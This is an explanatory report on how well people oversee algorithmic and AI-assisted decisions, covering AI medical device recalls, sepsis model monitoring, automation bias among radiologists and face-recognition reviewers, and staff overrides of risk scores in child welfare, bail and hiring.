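Recalls are another sign of faults that surface after launch. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that reads scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 such devices (4.8%) had been recalled, half of them within 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study.

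That count means little without a comparison to devices that weren't recalled, since 70% of those might lack a study too. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* makes this comparison with a statistical model, in which missing information on clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

The link could have other causes. Users have more chances to notice a fault in a widely sold device, and a device that has been on the market longer has had more time to be recalled. Large companies may sell more units and also be better at reporting problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined whether the manufacturer was publicly traded as well as whether the device had clinical validation.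 A company may also have run a study without publishing it, so missing information does not prove that no study was done.

Recalls, like enforcement cases, involve only faults that someone has noticed, so they are weak evidence of how many faulty devices are in use. Recalls also vary in severity, and the FDA's records show few AI-enabled devices formally withdrawn from the market.

### Committees and continuous monitoring

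In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive models said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating them, and 74% named more than one accountable party. Chang and colleagues compare this with the three lines of defence in banking. The comparison is loose because several parties can share responsibility without any of them being independent of the department that wanted the model.

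Much of the writing on these committees is advice. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 frameworks and found that 16 emphasised monitoring and maintenance. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* recommends committees that include data scientists, clinicians, legal and ethical experts, and patients. Recommendations cannot show how many models committees stopped, how soon they noticed drift or what the work cost.

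Singh became interested in the Epic model after Michigan's health system asked him to chair a committee overseeing machine learning, so the 2021 test grew out of the health system's own oversight. Mass General Brigham ran its silent test before considering whether to show clinicians the scores. Its staff had to match the model's inputs to local records, train it on about 250,000 visits and stays, write database queries for three definitions of sepsis, and check 35 randomly chosen patient records. A small hospital would struggle to find people for that work.

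Mass General Brigham also calculated the AUC every week for 24 weeks and found no drift. Smaller hospitals could not monitor a model so closely because they have too few cases. The study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, and together they recorded 102 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3, or about two a week each. Even with both hospitals' data for the whole period, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for all nine hospitals. A single small hospital has the same difficulty as a German bank with a handful of defaults a year, and pooling data across hospitals would help in the same way.

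A model's performance can also vary without a lasting decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed near 0.70 for 19 weeks after launch but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. An alarm triggered by any drop of 0.04 might have gone off even though the model was not getting steadily worse. The same review reports that most hospitals that monitored their models had no continuous way of detecting drift.

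### From finding a fault to preventing harm

The Michigan results appeared in June 2021, and Epic released the revised model in November 2022. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the original. All four health systems in the 2026 test had relied on the original for their alerts before switching. Michigan switched last, in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers reported the problem.

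Keeping the original model may have been defensible, since a weak model can still identify some patients whom clinicians would miss. But the delay makes it hard to tell from the date of a test when patients benefit from it. A silent test before launch could avoid the delay, provided the hospital is willing to leave a disappointing model switched off.

Replacing a model with a more accurate one does not guarantee better care. An alert helps a patient only if it arrives before clinicians suspect sepsis, they act on it, and the earlier treatment makes a difference. Clinicians may ignore a correct alert among twenty false ones, or follow a wrong one. At Michigan, 60% of the patients whom the original model missed got antibiotics in time anyway, so many of its misses probably did little harm.

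None of the three tests of the revised model shows whether it saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their test to measure deaths, and scores that clinicians do not see cannot change treatment. To find out, a hospital would have to compare deaths and treatment times between similar patients whose clinicians did and did not receive the alerts.

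## Experiments on people reviewing algorithmic advice

Hospital records can show how often a sepsis alert is wrong, but not whether a particular doctor would have noticed the error. To study that, researchers give people cases with known answers and deliberately put errors in the accompanying advice.

In a complete experiment, people judge cases without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Suppose loan officers decide 70% of files correctly without advice, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Their catch rate is 40% and their false override rate is 10%. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with unaided work, which is a direct measure of automation bias. Without the unaided condition, a catch rate of 40% might only mean that the files were hard.

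People who judge the same case twice may remember it, so researchers often leave several weeks between sessions. They also tend to plant far more errors than a working model would make, so that each participant sees enough of them. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so participants probably catch a larger share in these experiments than they would in daily work.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

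In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising findings on breast scans. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, though no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

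The table gives the results for those 40 scans. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, and the last column is calculated from the two rates.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Wrong suggestions corrected | Correct suggestions changed | Wrong ratings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 20% | 20% | 15.3 |
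| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 25% | 19% | 14.3 |
| 5 very experienced | 11 years | 46% | 18% | 11.5 |

A reader who copied every suggestion would have got 12 ratings wrong. The two less experienced groups did worse than that, and the very experienced readers did only slightly better. At the same error rates, even the most experienced readers would have got about eight ratings wrong if the system had been wrong on two scans instead of 12. However, any departure from the right category counted as an error, and some departures may make little difference to a patient's care.

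According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a median score of two.

The fall from 80% correct with good suggestions to 20% with bad ones overstates the harm from bad suggestions, because it also includes any benefit from good ones. Nobody rated the scans unaided, so the two effects can't be separated. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the right ones raised it by 20.

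### The same scans with and without AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram readings made with and without a commercial AI system. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with the system's marks on the images. The researchers had chosen the scans so that the system would miss 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI.

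The system wrongly marked 14 healthy scans. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these scans with the AI and 21% without it. Automation bias doesn't explain this result, because it should have led readers to call more of these women back for tests. The system gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy scan with three marks scored between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI.

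The readers may also have become less willing to call women back by the AI-aided session, which always came second. That would raise accuracy on healthy scans and lower it on cancers, so part of the 32-point loss might have nothing to do with the AI. Having half the readers start with the AI would have separated the two effects.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane attributes the readers' missed cancers to this drop. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

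*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how an AI's false alarms affect people checking brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI findings. Where the AI had marked something harmless, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. The very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times, but with so few readers the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

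AI support can also improve overall accuracy. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and Pesapane describes a study from July 2026 in which AI support brought general radiologists' detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. Readers in such studies could still do much worse on the cancers the AI misses. If a system misses 15% of cancers and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on those, a gain of six points on the other 85% more than offsets the loss. In the NHS experiment, where the system missed 35% of the cancers, they would have needed a gain of about 17 points.

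### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The largest of these radiology experiments found a different mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged each answer against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

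The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their diagnoses became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average did not show that AI predictions helped radiologists when the system was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. An uncertain prediction should be harmless, since a radiologist with better evidence can ignore it.

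Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two errors of reasoning. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. On its own, this error would reduce the gain from AI but could not turn it into a loss. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease is present in half of all cases, and a shadow on the image raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI reports 80% because of the same shadow. The correct probability is still 80%, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

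People who give advice too little weight will still follow some of it into error, so this finding need not contradict the evidence of automation bias. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 38 of the 50 suggestions were correct, so a novice with five months' experience may have had good reason to trust them. A low catch rate shows that reviewers fail to correct errors, but researchers must also work out how much trust a model's record deserves before they can conclude that reviewers trust it too much.

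### Advice from a language model

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* tested radiology residents, who rated breast images and chose each patient's next step in care. In some cases, they first saw a wrong risk estimate attributed to a language model. The wrong estimates had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of the ratings, but they made the choices about care significantly worse. Residents changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly. They gave a wrong rating but chose the right care in 4.3% of evaluations.

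In those cases the residents recognised what the image showed but let the error reach the patient's care, so the error counts as missed. From the residents' ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that the wrong advice did little harm.

Language models write fluently and sound confident, so reviewers might find their errors harder to resist than errors in a bare score. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

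### Knowing when to trust the model

To improve on a model, reviewers have to override it in the right cases. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *Disparate Interactions* with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers estimated how risky it would be to release defendants before trial, and earned more for accurate predictions. Those who also saw a model's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score also led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

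*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a second experiment, which added loan decisions and tested several ways of presenting the score. Some of these improved participants' predictions, but with every version participants could not tell how accurate they or the model were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

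Neither experiment provides a catch rate, because a risk score is a probability. If a defendant with an estimated risk of 20% misses a court date, the estimate may still have been right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in over 95% of the combinations a person made the final decision. The table gives differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

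| Performance of people and AI together | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| – where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| – in decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| – in creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

One of the pooled papers tested three tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, and results differed sharply between two of them. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. The AI got 27% of the birds wrong and people with its advice got only 10% wrong, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its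 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

Organisations often adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff. In the experiments where the model outperformed people, adding a person made decisions less accurate on average than leaving them to the model. But most of the experiments measured overall accuracy, and an organisation may accept more small errors if its reviewers prevent a few disastrous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about medical diagnosis and bail.

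The averages are also a poor guide to any single case. In the comparison with the better of the person or the algorithm alone, nearly 98% of the variation came from something other than sampling error, such as differences between tasks. The gain of 0.64 over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favoured studies showing such a gain. They found no such signs for the other comparison.

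### False matches in face recognition

Face-recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software reports as matches. A higher threshold lowers this rate, but the false matches that remain are the ones with the highest similarity scores. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these false matches are also harder for people to detect.

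The researchers compared photographs of 2,087 people, almost nine million pairs in all, using four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they chose the three highest-scoring usable false matches from each of three bands of similarity. They added three true matches that scored just above the top band. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". The analysis counted "not sure" as "different".

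The last two columns of the table apply the results to 10 million comparisons of different people.

| Band, by false match rate | False matches caught | *d′* | False matches in the band | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 91.5% | 1.81 | 9,000 | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 90% | 1.70 | 900 | about 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 79% | 1.24 | 90 | 19 |

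Volunteers missed 21% of false matches in the strictest band, about two and a half times the share they missed in the loosest band. The paper's discussion says that detection fell by more than half, but its results show a fall only from 91.5% to 79%. A strict threshold still leaves far fewer false matches after review. The table implies that about 875 would get past reviewers at a setting of 1 in 1,000, compared with about 19 at 1 in 100,000. At the stricter setting, at most ten more would come from the range above the top band, which the researchers did not test.

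The volunteers also rejected 33% of the true matches. (The paper's discussion section rounds *d′* in the strictest band to about 1, which would imply 44% at a catch rate of 80%, but the measured value of 1.24 fits the 33%.) At these rates, review reduces total errors only if at least 29% of the matches that the software reports are false. Out of 10,000 reported matches with 100 false ones, reviewers would reject 79 of the false matches and almost 3,300 of the true ones. Police might accept that if the alternative is a wrongful arrest and a rejection only leads to further checks, but an airport probably would not.

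The 33% is uncertain because it rests on six pairs of photographs. The researchers chose these pairs for their low scores, so reviewers would probably reject fewer ordinary matches. The volunteers also saw three false matches for every true one, which may have made them readier to answer "different" and so raised both the catch rate and the number of wrongful rejections. They were never told the software's decision. A border officer who knows that the software has reported a match may be more inclined to agree, and so catch fewer false matches than the volunteers did.

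Volunteers did better with some algorithms than with others, although the four were about equally accurate on their own. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that volunteers missed about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Each algorithm had only three pairs in that band, so one unusually deceptive pair could account for much of the difference.

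### Do professionals do better?

Volunteers and online workers have little training and little at stake, so their results may understate what professionals can do. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participants, but the large variation between tasks could make a real difference hard to detect.

The radiology experiments provide better evidence. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why they failed to benefit from AI. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before, and all of them studied 50 examples of the system's output before they began.

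Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice in the mammogram-rating experiment and apparently removed it in the aneurysm experiment. But readers with a median of 14 years' experience did much worse on the cancers that their AI missed. The kind of error may explain part of this contrast, because an expert can examine and dismiss the spot marked by a false alarm, whereas a missed cancer has no mark to prompt a second look. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers behind the NHS experiment draw a similar lesson and advise makers of such systems to prioritize reducing missed cancers over reducing false alarms. The groups of very experienced readers were tiny, so this explanation needs a larger test.

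Trained face examiners have outperformed ordinary people in earlier studies, and Edakoth and colleagues expect them to catch more false matches. But they note that many organisations use reviewers without formal training, or don't give reviewers time for the feature-by-feature comparison that examiners learn. Volunteers may be a fair stand-in for the reviewers at those organisations.

Artificial tasks can also make reviewers look worse than they are by withholding information they would have at work. A loan officer can call an applicant, and a radiologist normally sees the clinical history that improved diagnoses in the chest X-ray experiment. On the other hand, participants know someone is checking their answers, and they see errors far more often than they would at work. In Taib and colleagues' test, 23% of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed, whereas a screening reader might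 go weeks without seeing one.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Reviewers who use one system for years have more time and might learn where it fails, but staff at work often find out much later, if at all, which of their decisions were wrong.

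## Staff overrides in child welfare, courts and hiring

Researchers who study staff at work face the selective labels problem again. They cannot simply count how many overrides turned out well, because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

Researchers have looked for situations that allow a comparison. When a software fault produces wrong scores, they can compare how staff respond to wrong and right ones. When a court rota sends similar defendants to different judges, they can estimate how the people one judge detained would have behaved if released. And if researchers randomly choose the cases in which staff see a score, any later difference between the two groups must come from the score or from chance.

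### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

When someone reports possible abuse to the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to be reported again or removed from home. The worker sees a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels an investigation "mandatory", though the worker can still decide against one with a supervisor's approval.

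A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros instead of real data, including data on families' past contact with child welfare. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score staff saw and what they did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

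Staff investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label. They investigated 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels. The published figures don't include an exact override rate for correct labels, but it can be estimated at about 29%, because staff investigated 71% of all reports that should have carried the label, and that rate hardly varied with the score staff saw.

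Treating these as a catch rate and a false override rate gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.4, compared with 1.5 for the loan officer in the earlier worked example. This probably underestimates the staff. The county did not expect them to investigate every high-scoring family, so some overrides of correct labels were good decisions. Most faulty scores were also close to the correct ones, and a label counts as wrong even if the score was 18 and should have been 17.

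Staff did much better when the fault made a score too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that score range. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a high-risk report as when the label was displayed.

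Call workers could do this because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. But they might not catch errors in a model's assumptions, which no record would contradict.

The tool displayed a score but not the inputs used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen the inputs, but might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records. Without them, workers corrected many individual decisions, but the fault kept producing wrong scores.

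The results are harder to interpret because the fault affected some kinds of families more than others. A zero lowers a family's score only if the true value was not zero, so the underestimated families had more history on file and perhaps more alarming calls. Staff may have investigated because of the call, without suspecting that the score was wrong. The recalculated scores also used later versions of the records, and an investigation could have changed who was listed as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that such changes affected scores less than the fault did.

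### Who bears the errors

Overrides can also change which families a model's errors affect. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same tool in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced this bias by overriding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in racial disparities after the tool's launch, with investigation rates falling slightly for Black children and rising slightly for white children. The two results are compatible because Cheng's team compared staff who used the tool with the tool acting alone, while De-Arteaga's compared the same agency's decisions with and without the tool.

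Staff overrides can narrow a racial gap without making decisions more accurate. Suppose a tool recommends investigating 50 of every 100 Black children reported and 35 of every 100 white children. Staff could reduce the gap from 15 points to five by cancelling ten needless investigations of Black children, or by cancelling ten that would have uncovered abuse. The gap would be the same either way, but the harm would be very different. To tell which kind staff cancelled, researchers need to know what happened to the children nobody investigated.

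### A trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used Colorado hospital records to measure harm in a randomised trial at a county child-protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. They could use these records because hospitals treat injured children whether or not an agency has investigated their families. Teams of about five social workers reviewed each report. For randomly selected families, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

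Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams chose different families to investigate, and more of their investigations went to children who were being harmed. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that with the score they no longer had to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation and recent changes at home. The benefit was concentrated in the more complicated cases.

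Grimon and Mills also found that access to the score roughly halved the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. These estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

The trial measured what a score adds to staff judgement. An organisation deciding whether to keep human review needs to know what staff add to the score. Measuring that would have required a group of cases decided by the algorithm alone, which legal and practical obstacles ruled out. Grimon and Mills estimated the comparison instead and concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better than the score alone. This conclusion is less secure than the finding on injuries because it doesn't come directly from random assignment.

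### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

A judge may override an algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, isolated the disagreement about risk by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the number who missed a court date or were arrested again with the number who would have done so if the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

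Judges had detained some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, while others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again) against the share released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for different score cut-offs.

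The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though the standard error of this estimate is 14 points. The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, because judges released only 83% of defendants. About 13 of every 100 defendants were released and committed misconduct. That figure would have been about 15 if judges had released everyone and about 11 if they had followed the algorithm's ranking.

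Money bail complicates the comparison because a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail and counts as detained, even if the judge expected him to pay. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore reflect which defendants could pay. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges set money bail more often and did worse among the defendants released on it.

### The judges who did better

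The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The differences between judges don't seem to be due to luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated with their performance in the second half (0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise).

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar cases. Years of experience, political party, sex and race did not predict which judges did better. Past work as a police officer was the only background characteristic with a statistically significant link to performance, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

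The better judges differed from the weaker ones in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained new algorithms to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so the additional information must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever else they considered must have made their decisions less accurate.

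The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that pretrial staff had noted, such as a threat to a victim. After hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges placed more on demographic factors such as race.

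These comparisons define the better group loosely, including every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. A court would struggle to define the group more strictly. The average judge released about 500 defendants in about 610 cases. With a misconduct rate of 14%, the standard error for one judge is about 1.5 percentage points, so a judge whose true rate was 2.4 points worse than the algorithm's could easily look no worse than average, or even better than the algorithm. A bank ranking its loan officers by the quality of their overrides would have the same problem.

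### The pretrial trial in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict the bail results. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new offence or commit a new violent offence. A formula converts the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases.

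| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |
| All cases | 30% (284 of 943) | 24% (232 of 948) |

The recommendation moved the judge's decisions towards it by about six percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. A decision was wrong if the judge set cash bail for a person who would have stayed out of trouble or a signature bond for one who did not. The override rates of 11% and 48% are close to those in the mid-Atlantic city.

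The researchers could measure this change without knowing how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so both contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge gives signature bonds to ten more of these people in one group than in the other, she imposes cash bail on about ten fewer of them.

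No case was decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range for how it would have performed. They concluded that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, whether or not the judge saw the score. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

Part of the reason is that the recommendations were for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working alone imposed it in 25%. Only about 5% of the people in the data were later arrested for a violent offence. If about the same share would have been arrested had everyone been released on a signature bond, then by this measure the recommendations had to be wrong in at least 31% of cases, however well the scores ranked people, and the judge in at least about 20%. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences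 in strictness by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County recommendations could therefore come from a useful ranking with a badly placed cut-off, which the county could move.

Strictness may not be the whole explanation, though. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied the weight given to a missed offence relative to an unnecessary cash bail. The data did not clearly favour the score alone at any weighting from 1 to 100 in either direction. For violent offences, the score's results were clearly worse than the judge's even when an unnecessary cash bail counted as little as 0.35 times as much as a missed offence.

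The results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Grimon and Mills add that the trial evaluated only one judge. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city varied so much that the Dane County judge might simply be better than most. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Dyevre reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

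### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers can soon see how a new worker turns out, but not how rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for the same type of low-skilled service job, similar to call-centre work or data entry. Half the workers left within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay. They introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but still let managers hire whom they liked. Workers hired with the test's help stayed about 25% longer.

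The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. She has passed over six greens for the yellow, which makes six exceptions. She could have made at most 50, by hiring five yellows, so her exception rate is 6/50, or 12%. The average rate across groups of applicants was 22%.

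Hoffman and colleagues found that workers left sooner if they were hired by managers who overruled the test more often, even when the comparison was between managers at the same location and allowed for applicants' test scores. This suggests that managers were not overruling the test only when they knew something useful, because those who did it more often would then have made better hires. There was also no sign that overruling the test improved output per hour, which the firms recorded for about a quarter of the workers, so the data don't support the explanation that managers were choosing people who worked faster but stayed for less time.

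The data don't include declined job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has turned her down appears to have overruled the test. If green applicants avoid an unpleasant workplace and the people who accept jobs there soon quit, exceptions will seem to cause bad hires. Comparing managers at the same location reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The finding also compares managers with each other, so it doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake. A manager who makes two exceptions a year may choose them well. The evidence supports limiting managers who often overrule the test more than it supports banning exceptions. In the bail study, by contrast, judges who overrode more often were not reliably worse, so a court could not have used override rates to identify its weaker judges.

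### What information the model lacks is worth

The reviewers in these studies differed in how much information they had beyond the model's. Allegheny's call workers had the caller's account and the correct records. The bail judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a report containing the algorithm's scores, its inputs and a few other details. The hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendants no questions.

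Additional information helps only if it changes decisions in the right cases. Suppose 1,000 reported families have the same score, a child is being harmed in 200 of them, and the agency can investigate 200 families. With the score alone, it has to choose at random and finds about 40 harmed children. Now suppose 200 of the callers mention that a violent partner has recently moved in, and half of these families include a harmed child. A worker who investigates those 200 families finds 100 harmed children. But if she believes she is using her judgement and picks 200 families because of a detail unrelated to harm, she again finds about 40.

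A reviewer can also do worse than the model. If families' scores differ and she passes over high-scoring ones because of an irrelevant detail, she discards some of the information in the score and gains none in return. The weaker bail judges seem to have done something like this. Giving reviewers more information could therefore help some of them and make others less accurate.

### Feedback, incentives and aims

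Reviewers might learn which details matter if they found out how their decisions turned out. In Allegheny, a decision to investigate leads to a visit and a finding, but a worker who decides not to investigate may hear nothing more. The hiring managers were mostly recruiters who did not supervise the people they hired, so they may never have learned from a worker's early departure. None of these studies varied feedback, so its effect is uncertain. Experienced judges were no better than new ones, which suggests that practice alone taught them little. At the 15 firms, however, the benefit of the hiring test seemed to grow over time, perhaps because managers learned to use it.

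Incentives also affect how often people follow a model. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes the increase to judges risking less blame for a release that goes wrong if an algorithm recommended it.

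By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Override rates may therefore fall because reviewers are more worried about blame, even if their opinion of the model hasn't changed.

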